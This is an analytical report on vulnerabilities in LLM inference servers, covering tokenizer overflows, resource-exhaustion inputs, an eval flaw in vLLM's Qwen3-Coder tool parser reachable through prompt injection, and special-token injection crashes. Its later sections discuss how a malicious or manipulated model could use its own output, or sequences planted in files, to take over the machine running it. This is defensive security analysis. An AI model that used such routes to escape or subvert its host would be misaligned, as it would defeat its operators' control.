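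Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5654 · Hugging Face · Text-Generation-Inference* (2026) describes CVE-2026-0599, a flaw in an inference server made by Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for models. When the server ran a model that reads images, it searched the prompt for image links in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It fetched each linked file while validating the request, held the entire response in memory and made a copy. A link to a very large file could therefore use up the server's memory and network capacity. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 3.3.7.

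The reported effect was denial of service, with no memory corruption. But in this case a text prompt could reach a media decoder, which it usually cannot. If an application copied a web page's text into a prompt unchanged, the page's author could presumably have made the server fetch any file they chose. If the server's image decoder had contained a flaw like the one in FFmpeg, the page's author could have used a line of text to deliver a malicious file to it.

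### CVE-2025-52566: text that overflows the tokenizer

The third flaw was in llama.cpp's tokenizer, which processes every text prompt. Triggering it requires no media or embeddings, so it comes closest of the three to plain text corrupting memory. NVD's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) dates from June 2025, and llama.cpp's developers fixed it in build b5721.

According to GitHub's advisory *GHSA-7rxv-5jhh-j6xx*, the flaw came from mixing signed and unsigned integers. llama.cpp's tokenizer first produces the complete list of tokens, then checks whether it fits into the space the caller has reserved. It counts the tokens in an unsigned integer, which is 64 bits long on modern machines. For the comparison, however, the program converted this count to a signed 32-bit integer, which can be negative and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. A count one above that limit became −2,147,483,648.

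| Space reserved (tokens) | Tokens produced | Count after conversion | Space too small, according to the check? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 800 | Yes | Copies nothing and reports that it needs 800 |
| 800 | 800 | 800 | No | Copies 800 tokens safely |
| 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,648 | −2,147,483,648 | No | Copies one token too many |

In the last row, the program compares the reserved space with a negative number, so the size check passes. The copying loop then uses the original, positive count, and each additional token extends the overflow by four bytes.

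English text averages about four characters per token, so 2.1 billion tokens correspond to about 8.6 GB of English. A text that long would not work, because the same function receives the text's length as a signed 32-bit integer, which can represent at most 2,147,483,647 bytes. Beyond that limit the length becomes wrong, and the program either raises an error or processes only part of the text.

An attacker therefore has to get at least 2,147,483,648 tokens out of at most 2,147,483,647 bytes. Ordinary prose yields far fewer tokens than bytes, and even a text in which every byte becomes a separate token falls one token short.

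llama.cpp's server makes this harder still. According to the advisory, it calls the tokenizer through a shared function that reserves one slot for each byte of text, plus two if the tokenizer adds special tokens such as a start marker. The program also stores this sum as a signed 32-bit integer. With the two extra slots, the text can have at most 2,147,483,645 bytes, and the attacker needs three more tokens than bytes. The added special tokens could supply two of them. The tokenizer would have to create the third by lengthening the text, as some tokenizers do when they replace one unusual character with several common ones.

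Memory is another obstacle. The server would hold 2.1 GB of text, 8.6 GB of reserved slots and another 8.6 GB of finished tokens, or more than 19 GB before counting the copies made while it parses the JSON and applies the chat template. A machine that runs large models may well have that much. Uploading the text would take about three minutes at 100 megabits per second. A limit on the model's context length would come too late, because the server can count the tokens only after tokenization. A limit on HTTP request size would stop the attack at the start, and operators often put the server behind a web proxy that rejects requests larger than a few megabytes.

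The researcher who reported the flaw tested it in `llama-run`, a command-line program from the same project, and met two further obstacles. First, the older code for chat templates tried to reserve space equal to 1.25 times the length of the messages, which exceeded the permitted size and ended the attempt. The researcher switched to the newer Jinja templates, which do not reserve space this way. Then the code that splits text into words, which the most common type of tokenizer needs, called itself so many times that it used up the stack, a limited area of memory for function calls, and the program crashed before it reached the flaw. The researcher got past this by changing the model file to specify another type of tokenizer.

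A user who sends only text cannot change the server's model file, so with a typical model the huge prompt would have caused a crash by exhausting the stack. That is denial of service through text alone, but it does not give the attacker control over memory.

The advisory reports a heap overflow that could lead to remote code execution, but the `llama-run` code it quotes is more consistent with a simple crash. `llama-run` first calls the tokenizer without a buffer to count the tokens. If the check fails during that call, the first write should go to address zero, which operating systems protect, and the program should stop immediately. The server's shared function does reserve a buffer, so an overflow there could damage neighbouring data.

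Even then, the attacker could write only token numbers. A memory address on a modern computer takes up eight bytes, or two token slots. The lower half can have any of about 4.3 billion values, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens covers only 0.003% of them. The attacker could therefore rarely write a chosen address in full, but might still do harm by overwriting a length or a flag.

The severity score reflects some of these difficulties. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-52566*, an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team, gives a score of 8.6 and lists a local attack and user action as conditions. According to an assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025), a proof of concept exists, but attackers could not readily automate the attack. Every text input is a possible route to the vulnerable code, as the advisory states, but on a deployed server a 2 GB text would most likely hit a size limit,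 exhaust the memory or trigger an ordinary error first. A web page could deliver such a text only if an application fetched and forwarded the whole page.

The same mistake can be much easier to exploit when the limit is lower. If the program had converted the count to a signed 16-bit integer, the check would have failed at 32,768 tokens, a length that many models accept. GitHub's *GHSA-8wwf-w4qm-gpqr* describes the same error in a llama.cpp function that copies the text of a single token into a buffer. The function converts the text's length to a signed 32-bit integer before checking it. That text comes from the model file rather than a prompt, so the attacker would be whoever supplied the file.

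### Inputs that use up time or memory

Most of the later flaws triggered by requests let an attacker exhaust a resource. They do not require control over addresses, and some work with a single small request.

Structured outputs are one source of flaws. A client can specify the required format as a regular expression, a pattern such as "three digits, then a letter". An engine typically compiles the pattern into a table of states, each of which determines the characters that may come next. A short pattern can require an enormous table. For instance, if a pattern for text made up of the letters *a* and *b* requires an *a* exactly *n* places from the end, the program has to keep track of the last *n* letters at every point. This takes 2*ⁿ* states, which is about a thousand for *n* = 10 and more than a billion for *n* = 30. The pattern hardly grows, because only the number in it changes.

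NixOS's *vLLM*, an entry in the security tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS, describes a flaw of this kind. vLLM set no time limit on compilation in lm-format-enforcer, one of several libraries it can use for structured outputs, so a malicious pattern could stall the server. The entry calls the flaw a "missed sibling" of CVE-2026-55574, which suggests that the developers had fixed a related problem but not in this library. The flaw has a score of 5.3, for a limited loss of service.

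Invalid schemas and regular expressions have caused more abrupt failures. A schema describes the fields that a JSON text must contain, and tool definitions include one for their arguments. In vLLM from version 0.8.0 until 0.9.0, an invalid schema (CVE-2025-48942) or regular expression (CVE-2025-48943) could stop the server because vLLM did not handle the resulting error.

Someone who only types into a chat window normally cannot supply either. But an application that lets users connect third-party tools may forward schemas written by strangers, and a JSON schema can contain regular expressions. A tool's supplier could then attack the server without controlling any of the conversation.

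Images can exhaust memory because they expand so much when the server decodes them. A single-colour image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, with three bytes per pixel, can be compressed into a file smaller than 10 MB but takes up 7.5 GB once decoded. PIL therefore refuses images with more than about 179 million pixels by default.

*vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes how vLLM lost this protection in CVE-2026-116177. The code that prepares images for Nemotron-VL, a family of models from NVIDIA, changed PIL's limit when it started. PIL keeps the limit in one variable for the entire process, so the change applied to the whole process. A client without an account could then send crafted images until the server ran out of memory. Servers that never loaded a Nemotron-VL model never ran this code, so they were presumably safe. The flaw has a score of 7.5 and affected versions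 from 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.25.0.

The repair of the embedding flaw was incomplete for a similar reason, as PyTorch's check was also a process-wide setting. Such a setting may be harmless in a program that serves one person, but in a server that handles many requests at once, one piece of code can turn off a safeguard that another relies on.

In several flaws, the server lacked a limit or applied it too late. NVD's *CVE-2026-5497* describes how vLLM accepted a video as a series of separate images without limiting their number, so one request with thousands of frames could exhaust the server's memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-55646* describes a 25 MB limit on audio files that vLLM checked only after reading the whole upload into memory.

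Token numbers can cause the same problem without any media. vLLM offers a service that converts lists of token numbers from a client back into text. According to Lutra Security's *vLLM* (2026), versions before 0.26.0 processed these lists before checking their length against the limits, so a client with an account could consume large amounts of processor time and memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24271* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a comparable weakness in TensorRT-LLM that let API requests reserve GPU resources without limit.

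Some flaws in inference servers can't be reached through a request for text. LMDeploy, another inference server, can divide its work among several machines, which a proxy coordinates. OffSeq's entry on CVE-2026-137657 (2026), a flaw disclosed on November 26, describes how an attacker could exhaust the proxy's memory by sending requests to an address meant for preparing connections between the machines. These requests contain no prompt.

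The other disclosure concerns memory corruption in llama.cpp's RPC server, which lets one computer use the processor or GPU of another. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives it a score of 9.3. An attacker could ask the server for the addresses of its buffers and then make it write to any address they chose. The video attack also combined a weakness that revealed an address with one that wrote to memory. Here, however, both steps are commands in a protocol for trusted machines, so the text of a prompt cannot produce them.

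### What reports of single flaws can establish

The video flaw proves that the contents of a request could run an attacker's code on a widely used inference server, under default settings for a particular kind of model, without the model having to follow any instruction. The embedding flaw shows that a client could corrupt the server's memory. The tokenizer flaw is weaker evidence, because the test used a different program and a modified model file.

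Analysts disagree about how much weight to give to code execution that no one has demonstrated. For the embedding flaw that remained after the first fix, NVD's analysts counted only a loss of availability, which gives a score of 7.5. VulnCheck, in a *vLLM* advisory with almost the same description, also assumed full loss of confidentiality and integrity, which gives 8.7. The scores are not directly comparable because they come from different versions of the scoring system, but the underlying judgements differ too. Neither score is based on a published attack that ran code.

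The first account of a flaw may also be incomplete. vLLM's developers first presented version 0.11.1 as the fix for the embedding flaw, but two later advisories showed that some servers were still vulnerable. An operator who marked the problem as solved in November 2025 could have been exposed again after enabling embeddings.

These reports also don't include a count of the servers at risk, and the severity score doesn't measure it. OX Security's title refers to millions of servers, but the figure in its text is more than three million downloads of vLLM per month. One server may download the software many times, and automated tests download it without serving users. The attack also worked only where the operator ran a model that accepts video, so the number of vulnerable servers could have been far smaller.

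None of the flaws above allowed a text prompt of ordinary length to corrupt a server's memory. This is some evidence that such flaws are rare, since the tokenizer runs on every request and an error there should attract attention. But public databases contain only flaws that someone looked for, found and disclosed. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had tested long and unusual text as thoroughly as media files, which have been a familiar target in browsers and phones for decades.

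## Reported flaws triggered by the model's output

The embedding, video and tokenizer flaws all took effect before the model generated any output. An inference server also processes untrusted text after the model has run, when it searches the reply for tool calls.

### Why servers parse the model's reply

An application needs a function name and named arguments to run a tool, but a language model produces only text. Armin Ronacher, who created the Jinja template language, distinguishes between constraining the model's output during generation, as structured outputs do, and checking the reply afterwards. vLLM's automatic mode normally doesn't constrain the model, so a tool-call parser has to extract the function name and arguments from whatever text the model produces.

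The format of these calls differs between model families because developers choose one when they train a model. Ronacher gives an example that looks like XML, a markup language with strict rules, but is only a notation the developers found convenient for training. In this example, simple text goes directly between two tags, but a list of objects is written there as JSON.

vLLM's source code contains many such conventions. Hermes models write a JSON object between two tags, which the parser can pass to a standard JSON library. For Hunyuan-A13B, the parser has to skip any call that the model writes inside its reasoning. It also deletes the Chinese word for "assistant" from ordinary replies, because the word belongs to that model's chat template. A parser written for one family would miss or garble another family's calls, so the operator has to pick the right one when starting the server. NVIDIA's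 *Tool Call Parsing* gives operators of Dynamo the same instruction, whichever inference server they run behind it.

When a server streams a reply piece by piece, the parser has to decide from incomplete text whether a tool call has begun. vLLM's Hermes parser uses separate code for complete and streamed replies. It searches a complete reply for the text of the opening tag, but checks a streamed reply for the tag's token ID. If a model spelled out the tag in ordinary tokens, the same reply could therefore count as a tool call when complete and as plain text when streamed.

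Qwen3-Coder, a family of programming models from Alibaba, writes each tool argument as plain text between tags that give the argument's name, according to vLLM's description of the Qwen3 format. Unlike JSON, which uses quotation marks to distinguish the text "5" from the number 5, this format doesn't mark a value's type. The parser must also look up the expected type in the client's tool definition and convert the text.

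### CVE-2025-9141: tool arguments that ran as code

The function that made these conversions ended with a call to Python's `eval`, which also caused the Semantic Kernel flaw. The call was presumably there to handle lists, since `eval` turns the text of a Python list into an actual list. But `eval` also runs any other Python expression, with all the permissions of the server process. vLLM's parser passed the model's text to it unchecked, whereas Semantic Kernel ran a validator first.

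Accounts differ on how many arguments this affected. Kane (2026), in *LLMs could control their host machines by exploiting inference engines*, wrote that the parser passed almost every argument to `eval`. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* mentions only complex data types. The advisory that vLLM (2025) published, GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw, limits the flaw to arguments whose type was "not explicitly defined or recognized". vLLM's source code shows what happened to each type:

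| Type in the tool definition | What the parser did | Did the text reach `eval`? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Returned it unchanged | No |
| Integer or other number | Converted it, or returned it as text if that failed | No |
| True or false | Compared it with the two permitted words | No |
| None stated, or argument missing from the definition | Returned it as text | No |
| Object (a set of named fields) | Tried to read it as JSON | Only if that failed |
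| Array (a list) | Evaluated it | Yes |
| Any other type name | Evaluated it | Yes |

The advisory is therefore much more accurate than Kane's description. The `get_weather` tool in the earlier example takes two text arguments, neither of which would have reached `eval`. A version that accepted a list of cities would have been vulnerable.

The advisory's wording is still slightly misleading. A parameter with no stated type was safe, because the parser treated it as text. The "unrecognised" types included arrays, which are standard in JSON Schema, the notation for tool definitions, so an ordinary tool could expose the server. JSON Schema also lets a developer list several types for one argument, such as text that may be empty. The parser did not recognise these lists either, and evaluated the argument. Objects had little protection, because Python code is rarely valid JSON and would fail the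 first test.

`eval` also failed on some valid JSON arrays. Python's booleans are `True` and `False`, so `eval` raised an error on `[true, false]` and the parser returned the list as text.

The advisory's other two conditions are that the operator, at startup, turns on automatic tool calls and selects the `qwen3_coder` parser. The launch command in vLLM's *Qwen3 Coder 480B A35B Instruct*, a guide to running the largest model in the family, includes both options. An operator who set up this model properly for tool calls would therefore have met both conditions.

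OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) lists versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 as affected and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8, assuming the attacker has an ordinary account. Red Hat rated it "Important", one level below critical, because the attacker needed valid credentials. But vLLM doesn't require credentials by default, so an attacker needed them only if the operator had set up some form of login.

ranpox (2025) submitted the parser to the vLLM project on July 22, 2025. Gemini Code Assist, Google's automated code reviewer, marked the `eval` line as a critical vulnerability and pointed out that users can influence the model's output. It recommended deleting the line, which would have removed little functionality because the parser already returned values as text when a conversion failed.

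The same review criticised the parser's error handling, and vLLM's source code has the narrower error handling that it requested, right next to the `eval` call. The discussion contains no reply to the security warning. A maintainer merged the parser on the day it arrived, with seven of nine automated checks passed, and commented: "I'm force merging this to unblock model usage, after lint." (Lint is an automated check of code style.)

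Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting vllm package* (2025) credits Levi Gross with finding the flaw. vLLM's developers published the advisory on August 20 and, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, released the fix, version 0.10.1.1, the same day. The flaw had been in vLLM's main code for 29 days, but servers that were not updated stayed vulnerable longer.

A fix to vLLM does not automatically update copies of the parser kept elsewhere. *qwen3coder tool parser*, a file on Hugging Face's public hub, contains the same `eval` call and is written to register itself with vLLM, so an operator who loaded it could bring the flaw back on an updated server. Another copy there, *qwen3coder_tool_parser.py*, parses arrays as JSON and, if that fails, uses `ast.literal_eval`, a Python function that accepts only plain values such as numbers, text and lists. NVIDIA also adapted vLLM's parser,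 as documented in *core.tokenizers.text.parsers.qwen3_coder_tool_parser*.

### From injected text to code on the server

CVE-2025-9141 is a parser flaw that an attacker could exploit through a document by using prompt injection. The injected text had to make the model write a tool call containing the attacker's code, which the parser then ran on the inference server. Without the flaw, the application would just have received a strange argument.

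The attack was easier for a client with direct API access, which is the kind of attacker the advisory describes. Such a client writes the tool definitions, so it could declare an argument of a vulnerable type and then ask the model to copy text into it, which few models would refuse to do.

An attack through a web page could work only if the application offered a suitable tool, but the parser was lenient about what counted as a call. If a complete reply contained the start of a function tag but none of the usual tags around it, the parser searched the whole reply for calls. A model that quoted a passage from the page in the middle of a summary could have produced a tool call by accident.

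Many agents ask the user to approve each tool call before running it. Approval would not have helped here, because the parser evaluated the arguments before the application received the call.

A low success rate would not have protected a busy server either. If a malicious page steered the model at the 4.1% rate that Yang and colleagues measured for one plain injection, and the visits were independent, the probability of at least one success in 50 visits would be

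1 − 0.959⁵⁰ ≈ 88%.

The severity score is 8.8 for both attackers. The page's author needs no account, which raises the score, but depends on a user to bring the page to the model, which lowers it. These two effects cancel out in version 3.1 of the scoring system. An analyst who also rated the attack as complex, because the model might not comply, would score it 7.5.

No published experiment has carried out the full attack, from an injected document to code running on the inference server. Researchers have tested the two halves separately. Zhan and colleagues showed that text in a tool result could make agents call a tool of the attacker's choice. Ma and colleagues cite CVE-2025-9141 as an example of a flaw that depends on the model's output, but their tests replay prepared outputs because a live model's answers vary. In *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical*, Radway, Cheng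 and colleagues (2026) showed that a model's output alone could start an attack on a deliberately outdated server, but they had instructed the model to attack, so this was not indirect injection. The full attack would probably have worked on some servers in August 2025, but nobody has measured how often.

### Slow patterns and misread markers

Other parser faults have had milder effects. Eight weeks before vLLM added the Qwen3-Coder parser, the project disclosed a flaw in its parser for models that write tool calls as Python lists. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025), the parser searched for these calls with a complex, nested regular expression that took an extremely long time to process some texts.

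This happens because Python's matching code tries one possibility after another until something fits. Suppose a pattern asks for one or more groups, each of one or more letters, followed by a full stop. If the text is *n* letters with no full stop, the match must fail, but the program may first try all 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways of dividing the letters into consecutive groups. That is 512 attempts for 10 letters and more than 536 million for 30. Each extra letter doubles the work, so limiting the length of the reply is of little use against a pattern like this.

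The slow pattern in this flaw was part of vLLM, not supplied by the client as in the structured-output flaws, and the attacker needed only to influence the model's output. Safety training would probably not prevent this, since a meaningless run of characters contains nothing objectionable. OSV's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) lists versions from 0.6.4 until the fix in 0.9.0 as affected and gives the flaw a score of 6.5. The flaw could make the server unavailable but did not expose or change data.

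A parser can also put text in the wrong place. Kane describes a user's conversation with MiniMax-M3, an open Chinese model, about how it reasons. In one sentence of its answer, the model quoted the marker that normally opens its reasoning. vLLM treated the quoted marker as real, ended the answer there and returned the remaining words ("There, how was that?") as reasoning.

The user lost part of a sentence. The same confusion could be more serious if an application hid the reasoning from the user, or if a filter checked only the answer for forbidden content, although Kane reports neither. Forged markers in prompts create a similar problem, because there too a program has to tell a structural marker from text that merely looks like one.

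Parsers can also be too strict. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that vLLM sometimes rejected correctly written tool calls from the Kimi K2 model, often because of something earlier in the conversation. In 2026, users in the forum thread *Qwen3.5 Tool Calling finally fixed (possibly)* were still testing a patch for vLLM's Qwen3 reasoning parser, which mishandled tags in plain text and did not correctly track where reasoning ended. These faults make agents unreliable, but there is no evidence that anyone could use them to attack a server.

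vLLM's newer parser for Qwen3 handles reasoning and tool calls together. The tag that opens a tool call also ends the reasoning, and the server uses this change to decide when output constraints apply. A shared design should remove some of the disagreements between separate parsers. It also means that misreading one marker can affect several decisions at once.

### Is output a neglected route?

Kane's essay is mainly about a malicious model trying to take over the machine it runs on, rather than about a malicious prompt. That machine holds the model's weights, has enough computing power to run them, and often has privileged access to other computers in the data centre. The model can always reach the server's code through its output, which the server has to process. Kane argues that this code is likely to have flaws because vLLM supports more than 200 model architectures and its developers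 are under pressure to make it fast.

A parser handles harmful output the same way whatever its source, so the argument about flawed code applies equally to a model that someone else has manipulated with a prompt.

angry_octet and hobofan, two commenters on the forum Hacker News, disagreed about how unusual this problem is. hobofan argued that protecting the server's HTTP interface is not enough, since no inspection of the input can predict whether the output will be harmful. angry_octet replied that conventional code does all the parsing, so these are "garden variety" flaws that moderately competent engineers can prevent.

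angry_octet is right about the nature of the flaws. Programmers have known for decades not to run untrusted text through `eval`, and an automated reviewer identified this case immediately. Ma and colleagues provide some further support. They gave 41 flaws that depend on a model's behaviour to 20 combinations of repair software and language model, which fixed 25.8% of them on average. For the three that involved the parsing or routing of output, the software succeeded in 33 of 60 attempts, or 55%. The sample is tiny, but these flaws do seem easier to repair than most others that involve a model.

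Ordinary engineering may not prevent these flaws. The vLLM project released the code despite the warning, an easy alternative and a recent security flaw in another tool-call parser, because the developers wanted to support a new model quickly. Every new model with its own format creates the same pressure.

hobofan's point about input is also correct, but it matters less than it first appears. A filter that reads the prompt cannot guarantee what the model will write. The parser's developers don't need that guarantee, though, if their code handles every string safely, and such code protects equally well against a manipulated model and a malicious one.

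The evidence that output is a neglected route is mixed. Chromium's developers already have to treat everything a model writes as untrusted, so not everyone has overlooked the risk. The three parsing or routing flaws came from a collection of 2,888 vulnerabilities in AI software, which suggests that such flaws are rare or that few people have looked for them. Kane relies on one flaw that allowed code to run and one that misplaced a few words, and the second does not show that a parsing error would usually give an attacker control.

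Kane thinks generated images and audio are a less likely route at present. As far as he can tell, models generally produce restricted media tokens that a separate decoder turns into pixels or sound, so they cannot write arbitrary bytes into a file as the attacker did in the vLLM video flaw.

He also suggests that a model could store a harmful sequence in a file, a file name or a web address, where other models would later read it. An agent might then trigger the attack on its inference server just by listing a directory. Nobody has demonstrated this. A sequence for CVE-2025-9141 would have worked only if the server ran a vulnerable version with the right parser and a suitable tool, and the model repeated the sequence in the right form. But an attacker could leave such text in a public code repository with almost no effort and without knowing which servers were vulnerable.

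## Experiments that crash servers with special tokens

Special tokens can crash a server with far less text than the 2 GB that the llama.cpp tokenizer overflow required. Pengyu Ding and Ziteng Xu presented three such crashes at Black Hat Europe, a security conference in London with talks scheduled for December 10 and 11 (Black Hat, 2025). Ding was a doctoral student at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, and Xu was a security engineer at Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay.

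They called their method token injection. The attacker types the text of a reserved token into an ordinary message, and the tokenizer converts it into the real token. The attacker needs no inside knowledge, because publishers of open models list these tokens in a public configuration file. Forged speaker markers can strengthen a prompt injection, but media markers caused all three crashes.

### Markers without media

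A language model depends on the order of its tokens, so the server gives each one a position. For plain text, a running count is enough. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba that accepts images and video, instead uses three numbers per token, for time, height and width. For a text token, all three numbers are equal.

The documentation for AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for running models on its own chips, gives a 280-token example of this scheme. The first 12 tokens are text, at positions 0 to 11. Next comes an image of 16 rows and 16 columns, whose 256 tokens take height and width positions from 12 to 27. The text after the image resumes at 28, instead of the 268 that a running count would give. The server therefore needs the image's height and width before it can number the rest of the prompt.

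An older version of vLLM's source code shows how this led to a crash. The program searched the prompt for the token that opens a visual segment and counted how many times an image or video marker came next. For each marker, it looked up the dimensions of one file in a list built from the files in the request. If a user typed one marker but attached no files, the list was empty, so the program tried to read an entry that did not exist.

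A developer who pasted a description of the model's prompt format into a chat could have caused the same failure by accident. OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026) limits the flaw to servers whose models accept images or video. Text-only models have no images to number.

### Three kinds of failure

Ding and Xu sent text-only requests to three inference servers, which failed in different ways.

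| | vLLM | TensorRT-LLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Gemma 3 |
| Typed marker | Video | Image | Image |
| Requests needed | One | Two | One |
| Type of failure | Unhandled Python error | Failed assertions, including one on the GPU | Out-of-bounds memory access |
| Reported result | Engine crash | GPU worker crash | Engine crash |

A server can catch a failed lookup, reject the request and keep running, so that only the sender notices. In vLLM, the lookup ran in the GPU worker, which prepares work for many users at once, and no code there caught the error. The client received an HTTP 500 reply, a general server-error message, so the API server was still running. According to OSV, the worker exited only "in some deployments", where capacity stayed reduced until someone restarted the worker by hand. Ding and Xu's slides describe an immediate engine crash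 without that qualification.

Whichever description is more typical, Python's index check meant that the failure involved no memory corruption.

TensorRT-LLM's Python code makes a similar lookup, but much of the server is in C++. The first request left the server's records in a contradictory state, and the second crashed the GPU worker. One of the published error messages comes from a C++ assertion about chunking, in which the server reads a long prompt in several pieces. The assertion failed because the request was not in the phase when the server is still reading its prompt.

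The other message reports a "device-side assert", which means that a check inside a GPU program failed. The error appeared during a matrix multiplication, but the multiplication may not have caused it. The CPU and GPU work at the same time, so a GPU error may appear only when the CPU makes a later, unrelated call. After such an error, a process normally has to restart before it can use the GPU again, which explains why the second request crashed the whole worker.

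Ding and Xu called the effect of the first request "state corruption". This differs from memory corruption because a program can store a wrong value in the right place. Both published messages come from checks that stopped the program, and neither shows that the program wrote outside its reserved memory.

The Ollama crash is the best evidence for a memory error. The process ended in a segmentation fault, which occurs when a program tries to access memory that the operating system does not allow it to use. Ollama is written mostly in Go, which checks array indices, but it relies on C and C++ code for the model's arithmetic, and a mistake in that code could cause this type of crash.

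The published crash does not show, however, whether the out-of-bounds access was a read or a write. A read would not change memory, though in other circumstances it might reveal data. If it was a write, a short text prompt corrupted an inference server's memory, which none of the CVEs in the earlier sections allowed. Ding and Xu listed memory corruption among the possible effects of token injection and said that it "may lead to further exploitation", but they did not demonstrate any.

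Even if the out-of-bounds access was a write, the usual obstacles to remote code execution would remain, and an attacker limited to sending text can choose only the tokens and their order. This crash still deserves a closer look than the other two, because nobody has publicly explained how far out of bounds the access was or whether a different prompt could change that distance.

### Engines, cloud services and vendors

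According to the abstract in Thinkst's *Token Injection* (2025), Ding and Xu confirmed effects on six engines: vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama, Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference, and Apple's MLX, which runs models on Macs. They also tested NVIDIA NIM, Google Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, Hugging Face, Meta AI, and OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers. The slides also list SiliconFlow, a Chinese hosting company.

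The researchers distinguished crashes of the entire engine from failures that affected only the user who sent the request, so a confirmed effect does not always mean that the service went down. In the case studies, the entire engine crashed in vLLM and Ollama, and TensorRT-LLM lost the worker that runs the model. Meta considered its own case to affect only the user who sent the request. There is less evidence for SGLang, MLX and Text Generation Inference, because the talk had no case studies of them.

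The abstract also mentions two milder effects, "chat interruption and context pollution". For example, a typed end-of-turn marker could cut a conversation short, and a forged speaker marker could add messages nobody wrote to the history. These effects change what the model receives or writes, so they are closer to prompt injection than to server exploitation.

The two groups are harder to tell apart on a cloud service than on one's own machine. An outside tester sees an error reply, but the provider may have moved other users to a spare copy of the engine or restarted the failed one within seconds. With OpenRouter, the fault may lie with a different company from the one that received the request. The cloud tests are good evidence that typed markers reached vulnerable code in commercial products, but weaker evidence of how many customers would have lost service.

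The researchers reported the problem in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had fixed it, but of the six open-source engines, only vLLM was listed as fixed. The developers of SGLang, TensorRT-LLM (also made by NVIDIA), Text Generation Inference and Ollama had not responded. MLX's developers decided that the problem was not a vulnerability. That decision is easier to defend for software that people mostly run on their own computers than for a server with hundreds of users, but a stranger's text could still crash a personal assistant that reads web pages.

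### Repairs and related flaws since the talk

Of the three crashes, only the vLLM one clearly has a CVE (CVE-2026-44222). According to GCVE's copy of the advisory, it was published on May 5, 2026, about nine months after the original report and about five months after the talk made the method public. The advisory credits Ding and Xu and repeats their test on vLLM 0.10.0, so it confirms that the project accepted the finding but does not independently replicate it.

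The slides and the advisory conflict on when vLLM was fixed. The slides list the fix as December 2025, while the advisory lists every version up to 0.19.1 as affected and 0.20.0 as the first safe one. The first repair may have been incomplete, or the advisory may include some versions that were already safe. It is safer for operators to treat 0.20.0 as the first fixed version.

Ratings of the flaw also differ. The advisory's text describes it as high severity and says that an attacker needs no account, but its score of 6.5, which counts as moderate, is for an attacker who has one. The score would be 7.5 for an attacker without an account. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44222 vllm* (2026) gives the flaw a high priority. The correct rating depends on whether the operator has set up credentials.

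A newer way of numbering positions removes the mismatch that caused the crash. In the design that AWS Neuron documents, the program starts from the media files in the request and finds the part of the prompt that belongs to each. If the request has no files, the program looks nothing up, even if the user has typed markers in the prompt.

The same step in vLLM later crashed for another reason. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55514* describes how the engine stopped when a client sent a prompt embedding to a model with this three-number scheme. An embedding arrives without token numbers, but an assertion required them. The developers replaced the assertion with code that creates a list of dummy tokens of the right length, since the calculation needs only the length when there are no images. Version 0.24.0 includes this fix. A text prompt could not have triggered the flaw, and operators were exposed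 only if they had enabled prompt embeddings.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47475* (2026) records another TensorRT-LLM flaw, from July 2026, in which a request to the server could trigger a failed assertion and a denial of service. This is probably a different bug from the one in Ding and Xu's slides, because the assertion was in the thread that samples tokens, while theirs concerned the reading of prompts. The TensorRT-LLM and Ollama crashes from the talk do not appear to have a public fix or CVE.

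### A search for leaks between users

Ding and Xu also looked for ways to read or alter other users' conversations, which would be worse than a crash. They built a black-box fuzzer, which sends generated inputs to a program and observes only its replies, but it found none. The slides describe the result as a failure to find "low hanging fruit" and call for deeper research.

This is useful evidence against the idea that any odd combination of special tokens exposes other people's chats, but weak evidence that no combination does. A black-box fuzzer gets no information about which parts of the server's code its inputs reach, so it may test the same few paths thousands of times. It also has to detect leaks from the replies alone. A stray sentence from someone else's conversation might look like an ordinary model mistake, and if an input altered another user's answer, the change would appear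 on that user's screen rather than in the fuzzer's results.

Rare failures can remain even after a long series of clean results. If *n* random tests find nothing, the failure rate for inputs of that kind is probably below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, or 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 tests. But an attacker needs only one input that works, and it may be of a kind the fuzzer never generates. Random tests are particularly likely to miss errors that depend on the timing of several requests, and fuzzing with overlapping requests has since found cases in which one user's data affected another's answer.

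### The setting that treats markers as text

The `split_special_tokens` option could have prevented all three crashes by making the tokenizer treat the typed markers as ordinary text. Hugging Face added it to Transformers, its widely used library for running models, in August 2023, according to *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024). Willison tried the option with Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. By default, the tokenizer converted the marker for the assistant's turn into token 32001, which is reserved for that purpose. With the option on, it split the same text into six ordinary tokens.

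Willison was writing about a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the default behaviour to SQL injection. In that older attack, someone types a database command into a form field, such as one for a name, and a badly written program pastes it into its own command. Nothing in the combined command shows the database which part came from the programmer. Ding and Xu made the same comparison, which fits well because the server also receives the operator's markers and the user's text in a single sequence.

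The single sequence also makes the option hard to use. The chat template has already put the genuine markers into the string, so the tokenizer splits them along with the forged ones. The model then receives each turn boundary as a run of punctuation and letters that it did not learn to treat as a boundary, and the server can no longer find where an image belongs. Ding and Xu noted that inference servers would not start with the option on, and put the share of open models that use it at about 0%.

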